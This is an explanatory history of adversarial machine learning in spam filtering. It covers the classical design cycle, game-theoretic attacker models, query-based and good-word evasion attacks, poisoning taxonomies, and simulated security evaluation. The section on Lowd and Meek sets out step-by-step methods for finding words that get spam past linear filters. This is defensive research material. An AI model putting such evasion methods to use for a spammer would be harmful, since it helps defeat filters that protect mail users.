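# The pattern-classifier design cycle when an attacker can act: which steps must change

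## Up to 2000: the classical design cycle and what it assumes

Pattern classification is the part of machine learning that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or network packets into normal and hostile traffic. The program that does the sorting is a classifier. Its designers usually collect examples whose class they know and run an algorithm that fits a sorting rule to them, rather than writing the rule by hand. They then measure how often the rule errs on other examples, and return to an earlier step if it errs too often. This loop is called the design cycle, and it was textbook material by 2000.

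The classical design cycle works as long as its main assumption holds, namely that the data in operation resemble the data used to design the classifier. In many applications, someone has a reason to make the data differ. Spammers want their mail delivered, and intruders want hostile traffic to pass as normal. Since the early 2000s, researchers have therefore re-examined the cycle to find which steps must change when an attacker (a person or program that deliberately alters data to make the classifier fail) can reach the data. Their work builds on the classical cycle and its vocabulary.

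### From an email to a decision

Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, built a spam filter from 2,893 messages. The first author had received 481 of them as spam, and the other 2,412 came from the archives of a mailing list for linguists. Each message is labelled "spam" or "legitimate". The filter works on features, which are measurable properties of a message, here the presence or absence of particular words. With n chosen words, an email becomes a feature vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the email and 0 otherwise. The algorithm learns from a training set of labelled vectors. The designers keep other labelled vectors out of training as a test set, so that they can compare the filter's decisions with the true labels.

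A linear classifier turns x into a decision by giving every word a weight and adding up:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + w₀

The classifier labels an email spam when g(x) is zero or more and legitimate when g(x) is negative. For example, a toy filter might have weights of +1.2 for "free", +0.9 for "money" and −2.0 for "linguistics", with w₀ = −1.0. An email that contains "free" and "money" scores 1.1 and goes to the spam folder. Adding the word "linguistics" lowers the score to −0.9, so the email reaches the inbox.

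The weights come from the training set. Androutsopoulos and colleagues used a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates the probability of each class given the words in the message, on the simplifying ("naive") assumption that within a class the words occur independently of one another. This looks different from a weighted sum, but with yes-or-no features it is one. Write pᵢ for the share of spam messages that contain word i and qᵢ for the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose the filter labels an email spam whenever spam is more than λ times as probable as legitimate. Taking logarithms then gives

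wᵢ = log( pᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / (qᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) )

w₀ = log( P(spam) / P(legitimate) ) + Σ log( (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − qᵢ) ) − log λ

A word that occurs in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail gets a weight of about 3.2. The designers choose λ, which is how many times worse it is to block a legitimate message than to let a spam message in. They calculate every other number in the rule from frequencies in their own data.

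### The steps of the cycle

*Pattern Classification* (Duda, Hart and Stork, 2001), the second edition of a 1973 textbook, presents the design cycle as five steps: collect data, choose features, choose a model, train the classifier, and evaluate it. If the evaluation gives poor results, the designer returns to an earlier step. In the book's example, a fish-packing plant wants to use a camera to tell salmon from sea bass. The designer first tries the length of the fish, but the two species overlap too much. The lightness of the scales works better, and lightness and width together work better still, with a straight line dividing the two species on a plot.

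The designer wants generalization, meaning good performance on samples not used in training. Drawing a winding boundary that puts every fish in the training set on its correct side would be a mistake, because the boundary would follow chance details of those particular fish, and a new fish may well fall on the wrong side. This failure is called overfitting.

In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) proposed revising the whole cycle with an attacker in mind. They divide the same work into five slightly different steps.

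| Textbook cycle | Five-step cycle | In the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Data collection | Gather and label 2,893 messages |
| No box of its own | Preprocessing | Drop attachments and HTML tags; reduce words to their base form |
| Choose features | Feature selection | Keep the words that tell most about the class |
| Choose model; train classifier | Model selection | Settle on naive Bayes, estimate the weights, set λ |
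| Evaluate classifier | Performance evaluation | Count errors on messages kept out of training |

The textbook discusses preprocessing as a component of the finished system, between the camera and feature measurement, while the five-step cycle makes it a design decision. The cycle also puts training inside model selection, along with choosing the algorithm and tuning its parameters.

Aksoy (2019), in lecture slides that teach the same cycle, asks how a designer collecting data can know that the samples are numerous enough and representative. The classical literature has decent answers about how many samples are enough, but designers who follow it mostly have to assume that the samples are representative.

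For feature selection, Androutsopoulos and colleagues ranked every word by its mutual information with the class, a measure of how much knowing whether the word is present reduces uncertainty about the class. They kept the top 50, then the top 100, and so on up to 700. Beyond a certain point, extra words generally made the filter worse. Jain, Duin and Mao explain why in *Statistical Pattern Recognition* (2000), a review of the field's methods. Each new feature adds parameters to estimate, and with a fixed number of training samples the estimates grow less reliable. Their rule of thumb is at least ten training samples per class for every feature. By that rule, 481 spam messages would support fewer than 50 words, but most of the best-scoring filters used 100 to 300. Naive Bayes can probably use more words than the rule allows because it estimates each word's frequencies separately.

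Model selection matters more with flexible classifiers. A support vector machine (SVM) chooses the boundary that leaves the widest margin between itself and the nearest training samples, accepting a few errors where the classes overlap. It can draw curved boundaries by using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two samples are. The usual radial basis function kernel is exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²). As γ increases, the kernel narrows and the boundary becomes less smooth, until the SVM's decision function peaks around single training samples.

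### Counting errors

With spam as the positive class, a false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a spam message that it lets through. The true positive rate is the share of spam that the filter catches, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate mail that it blocks. When Androutsopoulos and colleagues treated both errors as equally bad, their best filter used 100 words and caught 82.78% of the spam, and 99.49% of the messages it blocked were spam. It therefore caught about 398 of the 481 spam messages and blocked about 2 of the 2,412 legitimate ones, a false positive rate below 0.1%.

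Accuracy, the share of all messages labeled correctly, was 97.1%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a filter that blocked nothing would have scored 83.4% on the same messages.

Accuracy also counts both kinds of error equally, even when one does more harm. If the mail server deletes blocked messages unread, losing one legitimate message may be as bad as reading 999 spam messages, so the authors repeated the evaluation with λ = 999. At that setting, blocking one legitimate message is worse than letting through all 481 spam messages in the corpus. The filter was better than no filter only when it used exactly 300 words, where it happened to block no legitimate messages and caught 63% of the spam. The authors concluded that it was not safe enough for that use. Here the design cycle worked as intended, because evaluation exposed a defect that the accuracy figure did not show.

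A designer can trade one error for the other by changing w₀, which shifts the threshold for all messages at once. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold, from one that blocks nothing to one that blocks everything. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve as the probability that a randomly drawn spam message scores higher than a randomly drawn legitimate one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Users are unlikely to keep a filter that blocks half of their legitimate mail, so Biggio and colleagues measure only the part of the area where the false positive rate is at most 10%. This partial area has a maximum of 0.1, and random guessing scores 0.005.

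### Estimating future performance from past data

All these measures require a test set, and labelled data are scarce. The designer could set aside a fixed portion for testing, but the estimate would then depend on which messages it contained. Cross-validation uses every message for both training and testing. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, a companion study on the same corpus, describes the ten-fold version, which splits the messages at random into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, repeats this until each part has been the test set once, and averages the ten results. Bootstrapping serves a similar purpose. It draws n messages at random, with replacement, from a collection of n, which on average selects about 63% of the distinct messages. The designer trains on the drawn messages, tests on the rest, and repeats the procedure many times.

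A designer who tries fourteen feature-set sizes and reports the best score has still used the test data to make a choice, so the score is a little too good. Gutierrez-Osuna's lecture course *Introduction to Pattern Recognition* includes the usual remedy, which is to split the data into three sets, for training, tuning and the final test. The spam study did not separate tuning from testing, though its authors doubted that anyone running a real filter could find the one word count that worked at λ = 999.

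The stationarity assumption comes in at the next step, when the designer reads the average as a forecast. Call the trained classifier f, and call the distribution from which the design data came p_D. The errors of f on held-out samples estimate the probability that f errs on a fresh sample *from p_D*. The designer wants the probability that f errs on a sample from whatever distribution holds in operation. Resampling cannot connect the two, because every sample it draws comes from the design data. An assumption has to do it. In the notation of Biggio and colleagues, with Y for the class, X for the features, and the subscripts tr and ts for training data and for the data that the classifier must then label:

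p_tr(Y) = p_ts(Y) = p_D(Y)

p_tr(X|Y) = p_ts(X|Y) = p_D(X|Y)

The first line concerns the proportions of spam and legitimate mail, and the second concerns what each kind of mail looks like. They can fail separately, with different results. If only the proportions change, the spam filter above still catches about 83% of spam and still blocks under 0.1% of legitimate mail, but its accuracy falls from 97% to about 85% on a stream with 88% spam, the highest proportion among the research datasets of the time. If the content of spam changes, the estimated true positive rate and ROC curve are wrong. Collecting ten times as many messages from p_D does not help with either failure, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

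The classifier relies on the same assumption. In naive Bayes, w₀ contains the ratio of spam to legitimate mail in the training set, and each wᵢ contains the word frequencies pᵢ and qᵢ. If these values change, both the weights and the forecast are out of date.

Even without an attacker, assuming stationarity was always partly a convenience. The messages in the spam study came from one researcher's inbox and a linguists' mailing list, a mixture no real mailbox has. Androutsopoulos and colleagues acknowledged that the legitimate messages were more topic-specific than most people's mail and called their conclusions preliminary.

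### Noise, drift and deliberate change

The classical cycle has ways of coping with variation in the data, and random noise is the easiest case. In the fish plant, the lighting fluctuates, the fish lie at odd angles and the camera produces static. Preprocessing removes some of this noise. The rest appears in both the training and test data, so it is part of p_D, and cross-validation counts the errors it causes.

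Gradual drift is harder because the distribution does change. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett argues for studying spam as it reaches a working mailbox and gives evidence of this change. In one user's mail, the daily proportion of spam ranged from 32% to 90% over a single month. The content of spam also changed over the course of a 2002 archive, with words such as "nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" surging together in one week during a wave of bank-transfer scams, and "christmas" surging at the end of the year.

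Designers can address part of this. For changing proportions and costs, *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* offers a method based on ROC curves that keeps every classifier that could be best under some combination of the two, so designers can choose once conditions are known. For changing content, the usual answer is to retrain on recent mail. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), a review, singles out the difficulty of telling a real shift from noise when retraining. A designer who reacts to every fluctuation ends up fitting noise. Drift also changes the test. Biggio and colleagues point out that an evaluation under drift measures how quickly the classifier recovers after the data have changed.

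Deliberate change is a different problem, which Fawcett discusses under a separate heading. When filters began to scan messages for telltale words, spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" or put invisible HTML comments in the middle of words. When filters began to weigh word frequencies, spammers padded their messages with ordinary English. Noise would seldom do this much damage, because it affects words regardless of their weights. In the toy filter, a random extra word would most likely have no weight, whereas a spammer who has worked out that "linguistics" has a weight of −2.0 needs to add only that word.

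Drift has causes unrelated to the filter, such as Christmas advertisements, which arrive whichever classifier is running. An attacker, however, changes messages in response to the classifier f, so the distribution in operation depends partly on f. A designer who compares two filters by cross-validation and deploys the better one therefore also influences the next month's spam. The messages used for the comparison were collected before anyone had a reason to evade either filter.

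## 2004 to 2012: the first models of an attacker who adapts

By 2004, spammers were already disguising telltale words and padding their messages with ordinary ones. That year, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu tested how well padding alone could get spam past filters. They took a spam message consisting of one sentence about spyware and a link, added randomly chosen words, and ran 1,000 versions of each length through two filters. When they added 100 dictionary words, a popular filter called SpamBayes accepted none of the versions as legitimate, but classed 978 as unsure. When they added 100 common English words instead, it accepted 943. The other filter, CRM114, caught every version, and the common words tended to raise its spam score.

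Wittel and Wu guessed which words would get spam past a filter, as spammers did. An attacker who knew the filter's weights would need far fewer words, and a designer who expected such an attacker could prepare. The first formal models of this contest between attacker and designer appeared in 2004.

### Filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described classification as a game between a designer and an attacker, each with costs. The attacker turns every spam message x into a message A(x) and leaves legitimate mail alone. Changes cost the attacker something, because a spam message that no longer sells the product is worthless. The designer pays to measure features, and gains or loses by each decision of the classifier f. With y for the true class, the two expected payoffs are

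designer: Σ P(x, y) [ u_D(f(A(x)), y) − cost of measuring the features ]

attacker: Σ P(x, y) [ u_A(f(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)) ]

where u_D and u_A are the values that each side puts on a decision, and W(x, A(x)) is the cost of the changes.

Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists in a simplified version of the game, but finding one is generally intractable, since even ten yes-or-no features allow 2¹⁰²⁴ different classifiers. They also thought it highly unrealistic to expect a real opponent to play optimally. For both reasons, they analysed a short sequence of moves: the designer trains a naive Bayes filter on untouched mail, the attacker responds to that filter, and the designer responds to the attacker.

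The attacker looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost that brings the score g(x) below zero. If that cost is less than the value of a delivered message, the attacker makes the changes, and otherwise sends the message as it is. Finding this set is in general a form of the knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly, but rounding the scores to whole numbers allows a fast approximate solution. When every added word costs the same, the attacker adds the words with the most negative weights first. Against the toy filter of the previous section, that means adding "linguistics" to a message containing "free" and "money".

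The designer's reply rests on the observation that the attack changes only one of the probabilities in the naive Bayes rule, the probability of seeing a given message among spam. Its new value is

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over all messages x for which A(x) = x′

For each incoming message, the filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that an optimal attacker would have turned into it. A message with "free", "money" and "linguistics" now looks suspicious because the sum includes the common spam message with only "free" and "money".

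An optimal attacker would never send "free" and "money" without camouflage, so the formula gives that plain message a spam probability of zero and the new filter lets it in. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *The security of machine learning* that the defence works against an optimal attacker but, if the attacker changes nothing, misclassifies some messages that the original filter got right.

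Dalvi and colleagues tested their method on the same messages that Androutsopoulos and colleagues used. In one scenario the attacker could add up to 20 words to each spam message, and in another replace up to 20 words with synonyms. The table shows the errors when the designer considers blocking a legitimate message ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

| Filter | Attack | Spam let through (of 481) | Legitimate mail blocked (of 2,412) |
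|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | None | 94 | 2 |
| Naive Bayes | Added words | 481 | 2 |
| Attacker-aware | Added words | 93 | 0 |
| Naive Bayes | Synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Attacker-aware | Synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The finding in the second row is better supported than the one in the third. Twenty words cut the share of spam the filter caught from 80% to zero, and cross-validation on the original messages did not reveal this weakness. The recovery in the third row is the most one could hope for in practice, because the simulated attacker had exactly the costs and strategy that the designer had assumed.

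When the game was repeated, the filter and the attacker did not always reach a stable state. With the heaviest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the filter's average payoff alternated between two values. Words that the attacker added in one round became common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. After the attacker dropped them, the filter treated them as signs of legitimate mail again, and the attacker went back to using them.

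### Finding the weak point by asking

The attacker in this game knows every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered that unrealistic and gave the attacker something more plausible, an email account behind the filter. The attacker can send test messages to the account and see which ones the filter blocks. Each test is a query. The attacker also has one message that the filter blocks, one that it accepts, and an ideal spam message x\*, the one that would sell best. The cost of sending some other message x is

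a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ\*|

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Lowd and Meek asked how many queries the attacker needs to find an accepted message whose cost is the lowest possible, or close to it. They counted a type of classifier as vulnerable if the number grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the size of the problem's description.

Linear classifiers are vulnerable in this sense. If the features are continuous quantities, the attack works as follows:

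1. Change the blocked message into the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the filter's decision flips. The last feature changed must have a non-zero weight.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message lies almost exactly on the boundary.
3. From there, move each of the other features in turn until the decision flips again. The distance gives that feature's weight relative to the first.
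4. Return to the ideal spam message and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, just far enough to cross the boundary.

The attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as desired, at the price of more queries.

With yes-or-no features, the attacker cannot approach the boundary gradually, since a word is either present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a particular word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, which means that no fast general solution is known. The attacker can proceed without that answer if all changes to the message are equally undesirable. The attacker starts from the accepted message, treats it as an altered version of the ideal spam, and undoes the alterations one by one, keeping each reversal if the message still gets through. The attacker then tries to replace pairs of remaining alterations with a single new one,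 and stops when neither kind of step helps.

The result never has more than twice the minimum number of changes. If a message with fewer than half as many changes also got through, its most useful change would outweigh the two least useful changes in the current message combined, and the attacker would already have replaced those two with that one.

Lowd and Meek ran this attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that their recipients had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which is also linear but has weights fitted to separate the classes directly. The attack chose from a list of 23,000 English words and typically disguised a spam message with 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. More than half the results were within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and the worst exceeded it by 50%.

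The attack needed many queries, so the threat is less immediate than one would expect from the theorem. The median was 261,000 queries for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy, though lists of 1,000 words cut it to between 9,000 and 25,000. In 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maximum entropy runs, the attack could not start because swapping words in the message body did not change the decision. Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyze in a proof, and a spammer who wants a reusable list of words has a simpler task than one who wants the best disguise for a single message.

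*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion paper by Lowd and Meek, covers that simpler task. They used queries to build a message that the filter only just blocked, then added dictionary words to it one at a time. A word was good if adding it got the message accepted. A refined version of the attack found the best words, and 30 of these were enough to get half of the blocked spam past either a naive Bayes or a maximum entropy filter. An attacker without queries could choose words by comparing their frequencies in news articles or Usenet posts with those in public spam archives. With the right source of English, this attacker would need 112 words to get the same share past naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy. Random dictionary words made messages look *more* like spam, probably because spammers had already been using them.

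The comparison between the two filters bears on the last step of the design cycle. At the same false positive rate, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam, so a designer who looked only at clean performance (performance on data that no attacker has altered) would have chosen it. But its most negative weight supplied 63% of the shift needed to disguise the median blocked spam message, compared with 13% for naive Bayes, and an attacker who could query the filter needed fewer changes to get spam past it than past naive Bayes. Against an attacker who could not make queries, naive Bayes was on the whole the weaker filter. Which filter is safer therefore depends on what the attacker can find out, which an error rate on past mail does not measure.

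### Sorting attacks by the data they touch

Both models concern an attacker who alters messages after training. Many filters retrain on incoming mail, so an attacker can also influence training by sending messages. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed a taxonomy with three axes that covers both kinds of attack, using an intrusion detection system as the main example. The 2010 paper extended the taxonomy and illustrated it with spam.

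The first is *influence*. A causative attack, also called poisoning, changes what the classifier learns by influencing its training data. An exploratory attack exploits the trained classifier without affecting its training. Evasion means altering an input to escape detection, as in all the attacks described so far.

The second axis is the *security violation*. In an integrity violation, the classifier accepts harmful inputs as legitimate. In an availability violation, it rejects legitimate inputs (false positives), or makes so many errors of both kinds that it becomes useless. The 2006 paper emphasized the errors of both kinds, while the 2010 paper focused mostly on false positives.

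Barreno and colleagues treat the third axis, *specificity*, as a spectrum from targeted attacks, which concern one particular input, to indiscriminate attacks, which can succeed with any of a broad range of inputs. Treating it as a binary choice gives eight classes of attack. The spam examples fall into four groups, each with a targeted and an indiscriminate form.

| | Integrity violation | Availability violation |
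|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | Send harmless mail that reuses the words of a future spam message | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail |
| **Exploratory** | Disguise spam words or replace them with rarer synonyms | Forge the victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounces and complaints flood the inbox |

For the first group, Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends an innocent message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both contain the same words, so a filter that only checks which words occur cannot tell them apart. If the filter learns that the innocent message is legitimate, it will also accept the pitch. The plan depends on the filter retraining before the campaign starts, and it would work less well for a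 pitch with a word such as "Viagra", which the filter has seen in spam many times.

The exploratory availability example hardly involves the classifier, because the flood consists of real bounces and complaints. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks of this class against learning systems, and suspected that an attacker without access to training has easier ways to deny service.

A single email can also belong to more than one class of attack. Padding a spam message with common words is evasion when it arrives. It also becomes poisoning if the filter later trains on that message as spam, because the filter then starts to treat those words as signs of spam in legitimate email too. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two tests in which common words reduced a filter's precision, the share of blocked messages that are spam, from 84% to 67% in one and from 94%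 to 84% in the other.

Influence also fixes the order of moves. Barreno and colleagues write H for the designer's whole procedure for turning data into a classifier, including feature selection and cross-validation. An exploratory attack then proceeds as follows:

1. The designer chooses H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure A_E for altering inputs in operation.
3. The designer applies H to untouched training data X and obtains the classifier f.
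4. The attacker applies A_E, using whatever is known about X and f, and the classifier labels the results.

In a causative attack, the attacker chooses a second procedure, A_T, at step 2, which shapes the training data before step 3. The attacker can then act both before and after training, and can plan the two actions together. In the watch example, A_T produces the innocent message and A_E produces the sales pitch. The other two axes don't change this order but determine the payoffs, that is, which errors the attacker wants and on how many inputs.

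In both versions the attacker can react to the classifier that the designer deploys. Dalvi and colleagues instead gave the designer the last move, so their attacker cannot respond to the attacker-aware filter. Designers in the real world can seldom count on this large advantage.

The order of moves shows which data each attack affects, and therefore which steps of the design cycle it can affect.

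| Attack | Data it touches | Steps it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Training data, and often inputs in operation as well | Data collection directly, and every later step that relies on the collected data |
| Exploratory | Inputs in operation only | None during design; it exploits the finished preprocessing, features and model, and makes the performance forecast wrong |

In the naive Bayes filter, for instance, the designer computes the word ranking, the weights and the threshold from the training messages. An attacker who wrote some of those messages influences all three. If the designer sets aside a tenth of the same collection for testing, the attacker has written part of the test set too. An exploratory attacker does not influence the design, and the designer may have carried out every step correctly for the mail that was available, but the choices are fixed by the time the attacker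 responds to them.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added a third type of security violation, privacy, in which the attacker uses the classifier's responses to infer confidential information from the training data. Such an attacker may not need to alter anything or cause any errors. This violation affects the data collection step, because what the designer puts into the training set determines what can leak.

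### Both sides moving at once

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, modeled the designer and the attacker as choosing at the same time, since an email provider does not publish its filter and spammers do not announce their next campaign. They also dropped the worst-case assumption, common in earlier work, that the attacker wants to harm the designer as much as possible. A spammer wants profit, which conflicts with the provider's aims but is not their exact opposite, so a designer who assumes the worst case may be too pessimistic.

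In their model, the attacker moves each training message xᵢ to a new position ẋᵢ, and the designer chooses the weights w. If all n messages count equally, the costs are

designer: (1/n) Σ ℓ(w·ẋᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ_D/2) ‖w‖²

attacker: (1/n) Σ ℓ(w·ẋᵢ, legitimate) + (ρ_A/2n) Σ ‖ẋᵢ − xᵢ‖²

Here ℓ is a loss that grows as the score favors the wrong class more strongly. The designer wants correct labels and moderate weights. The attacker wants every message to look legitimate but incurs a penalty for how far it moves each one.

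A Nash equilibrium is useful advice only if it is unique. If there are several, each player might prepare for a different one, and both could do arbitrarily badly. Brückner and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is unique whenever ρ_D·ρ_A ≥ 1 in the version of the game based on logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. This condition means, roughly, that large weights and large changes must together be penalized heavily enough.

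They tested the resulting classifiers on four collections of between 75,000 and 170,000 emails, training on old mail and testing on later mail in order of arrival. They scored each classifier by its F-measure, which combines precision with the share of spam caught. Across the test periods, the game-based logistic regression was significantly better than the ordinary version in 59 comparisons and worse in 5. The game-based SVM was better in 65 and worse in 2. This is better evidence than a simulation alone, because real spammers wrote the later mail. However, the test does not separate spammers' reactions to filters from ordinary drift, and a classifier that tolerates change in general would score well in either case.

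Without a simulated attack, the game-based version of logistic regression did worse than the ordinary version on mail from an email provider, with an F-measure of 0.924 against 0.957. When a simulated attacker played the equilibrium strategy, the ordinary version fell to 0.912 and the game-based version stayed at 0.925. The game-based version took up to 150 times as long to train, and its benefit shrank as the training set grew.

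A more basic difficulty was choosing the attacker's parameter ρ_A. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it from the most recent training mail, but its value made almost no difference there, although it mattered on the later test mail, so they had to set it by hand. Dalvi and colleagues also chose the spammer's costs themselves, at one unit per word and 20 for a delivered message. Such values are reasonable enough for an experiment, but a bank or a network operator has no obvious way to obtain them.

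The results were also hard to apply to other classifiers. The attacker's best response in the 2004 game depends on the form of naive Bayes, the query theorems of 2005 cover linear classifiers and a few simple logical rules, and the uniqueness proof of 2012 requires particular loss functions. Each group also measured success differently, by payoff, by queries and words, or by F-measure on future mail, so a designer could not use the findings to compare two candidate systems.

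The taxonomy applied to any classifier. Barreno and colleagues also described the routine that security engineers follow, which is to identify the classes of attack, evaluate the system against them, and then strengthen it. But their example of evaluation was a case study of poisoning SpamBayes, with attacks built for that filter. A designer choosing between two fraud detectors in 2012 could use the taxonomy's three axes to list the attacks that mattered, but would have had to devise a way to test the detectors against them.

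## 2014: the case for evaluating a classifier under simulated attack

In a 2014 paper, Biggio and colleagues revised the last step of the design cycle, performance evaluation, so that the designer measures how a classifier performs under simulated attacks before deploying it. They called this previously missing test security evaluation and aimed to make it work for any classifier.

### From resampling to simulation

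The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Cross-validation and bootstrapping give a valid forecast only if the data in operation follow the same distribution as the design data.
2. An attacker changes that distribution on purpose.
3. The design data do not reveal how many attacks will come, or of what kind.
4. The designer therefore has to simulate plausible attacks and measure the classifier's performance under them.

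The first premise is a matter of statistics, and the experiments of 2004 and 2005 on added words support the second. The third holds even though any archive of spam is full of attacks, because those attacks were aimed at earlier filters. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, quoted a joke making the same point about a standard collection of news articles: "the Reuters-21578 data set never tried to evade your classifier". They had already argued that designers of security systems should look for good performance under the worst attack rather than on average.

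The conclusion does not quite follow, because simulating some attacks may not help if nobody can predict them. Biggio and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that the attacker acts rationally towards a goal, within the limits of what he or she knows and can change. Given those limits and a particular classifier, the designer can work out the attacker's best attack.

Security evaluation estimates how a classifier would perform under a specified attack. For example, it might show that a filter would catch 60% of spam if spammers knew its weights and changed up to ten words per message. That result can be true even if no such spammer ever appears, whereas a cross-validation score of 95% is a forecast of how much spam the filter will catch. Biggio and colleagues call security evaluation a what-if analysis, a common practice in security engineering.

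### Reacting to attacks and anticipating them

Designers could also wait for real attacks and respond to them, as spam filter designers mostly did. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) uses image spam as an example. Spammers began to put their text into attached images, where filters that read only text could not find it, and in 2006 and 2007 they sent huge numbers of these images. Designers responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the images, which defeated both. Researchers turned to classifiers that used visual features of the images, and the volume of image spam later fell. These classifiers may have deterred spammers, or the images may have cost too much to generate and send.

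Biggio and colleagues call this a reactive arms race, and propose that designers simulate a proactive one before deployment.

| Step | Reactive arms race | Proactive arms race |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker analyzes the deployed classifier | The designer models the attacker |
| 2 | The attacker devises an attack | The designer simulates the attack |
| 3 | The designer analyzes the attack | The designer measures the damage |
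| 4 | The designer develops a countermeasure | The designer develops a countermeasure if the damage is serious |

In the reactive race, a spammer writes "che4p" for "cheap", the designer retrains the filter on the new spam, and the spammer finds another spelling. In the proactive race, the designer acts as both attacker and defender, and repeats the four steps until the remaining damage is acceptable. Biggio and colleagues expect this to slow the reactive race, because attackers will need more time, skill and resources to find a weakness. That is plausible, but their experiments measure the damage from attacks, not how long a tested classifier lasts in use.

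There is also a serious argument that reacting to attacks can be good enough. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) models a company's computer system as a graph in which each edge is a step an intruder can take, such as moving from a web server to a database. The defender spreads a fixed budget over the edges, and spending more on an edge makes it more expensive for an intruder to cross. A reactive defender knows only the edges that intruders have already used, and shifts some of the budget towards those edges after each attack.

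Barth and colleagues compared this defender with a proactive one who knows the whole system in advance but must commit to a fixed allocation. They measured the attacker's total gains divided by total costs. For any ε > 0, they proved that this ratio under the reactive defence is at most 1 + ε times the ratio under the best fixed defence, provided the game lasts at least on the order of 1/ε rounds.

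The proof requires that no single attack is catastrophic and that the defender can reallocate the budget without penalty. A spam filter nearly meets both conditions, since one missed message does little harm and the filter is easy to retrain. A fingerprint lock does not, because admitting a single burglar can be catastrophic. The model also assumes that attacks become gradually more expensive as the defender spends more, which is reasonable for a security department but not for a classifier whose decision can change with one word. So the result weakens the general claim that anticipating attacks is better, but does not undermine it where a first successful attack does serious harm.

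Rubinstein also co-wrote *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014), a chapter that acknowledges this result in a footnote but still recommends simulating attacks. By then, the Cagliari group around Biggio and Roli presented the two approaches as complementary. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) adds a practical reason to combine them, since design decisions can make later reactions easier. It therefore recommends measuring recovery time as well as accuracy.

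### The attacker model

To simulate an attack, the designer first has to describe the attacker. Biggio and colleagues divide this description, the attacker model, into a goal, five items of knowledge and four items of capability. The last column of the table shows the model for a spammer who disguises messages.

| Part | What the designer specifies | The spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The security violation, and how targeted the attack is | Get as much spam as possible accepted |
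| Knowledge | 1. The training data | Unknown, but not needed |
| | 2. The feature set | Knows which words the filter checks |
| | 3. The learning algorithm and the type of decision function | Knows that the filter is linear |
| | 4. The decision function itself, with its parameters | Knows every weight and the threshold |
| | 5. Feedback from the classifier | Not needed |
| Capability | 1. Influence on training data, or only on inputs in operation | Inputs in operation only |
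| | 2. Whether and how far the attack changes the proportions of the classes | No change |
| | 3. Which samples of each class the attacker controls, and how many | All spam, no legitimate mail |
| | 4. Which features the attacker can change, and how far | Any word, up to a maximum number per message |

The attacker's goal comes from the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues, but here it has to be a quantity that the attacker maximizes or minimizes. The spammer maximizes the share of spam that gets through. An attacker who wants to reconstruct a person's fingerprint from a recognition system's responses might minimize the number of queries.

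Brückner and colleagues preferred to assume that the attacker has a realistic goal, such as profit, rather than assume the worst case. Cárdenas and Baras point out that if the assumed goal is wrong, the classifier can perform worse than calculated. Assuming the worst case avoids this risk, because performance will not fall below the calculated value if the real attacker wants something else.

The knowledge items follow the design cycle, since each step produces something that an attacker might learn about. The worst case is an attacker who knows everything. In a more realistic case, the attacker knows the features and the algorithm but not the learned parameters. This attacker can collect similar data, perhaps label them by querying the real classifier, and train a surrogate classifier to practise on. If designers assume that attackers know even less, the classifier's measured security depends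 on keeping secrets. In *Wild Patterns*, a review of the field's first decade, Biggio and Roli (2017) doubt that any attacker knows nothing at all. To evade a malware detector that watches programs run, for example, an attacker must at least know that inserting code that never runs will have no effect.

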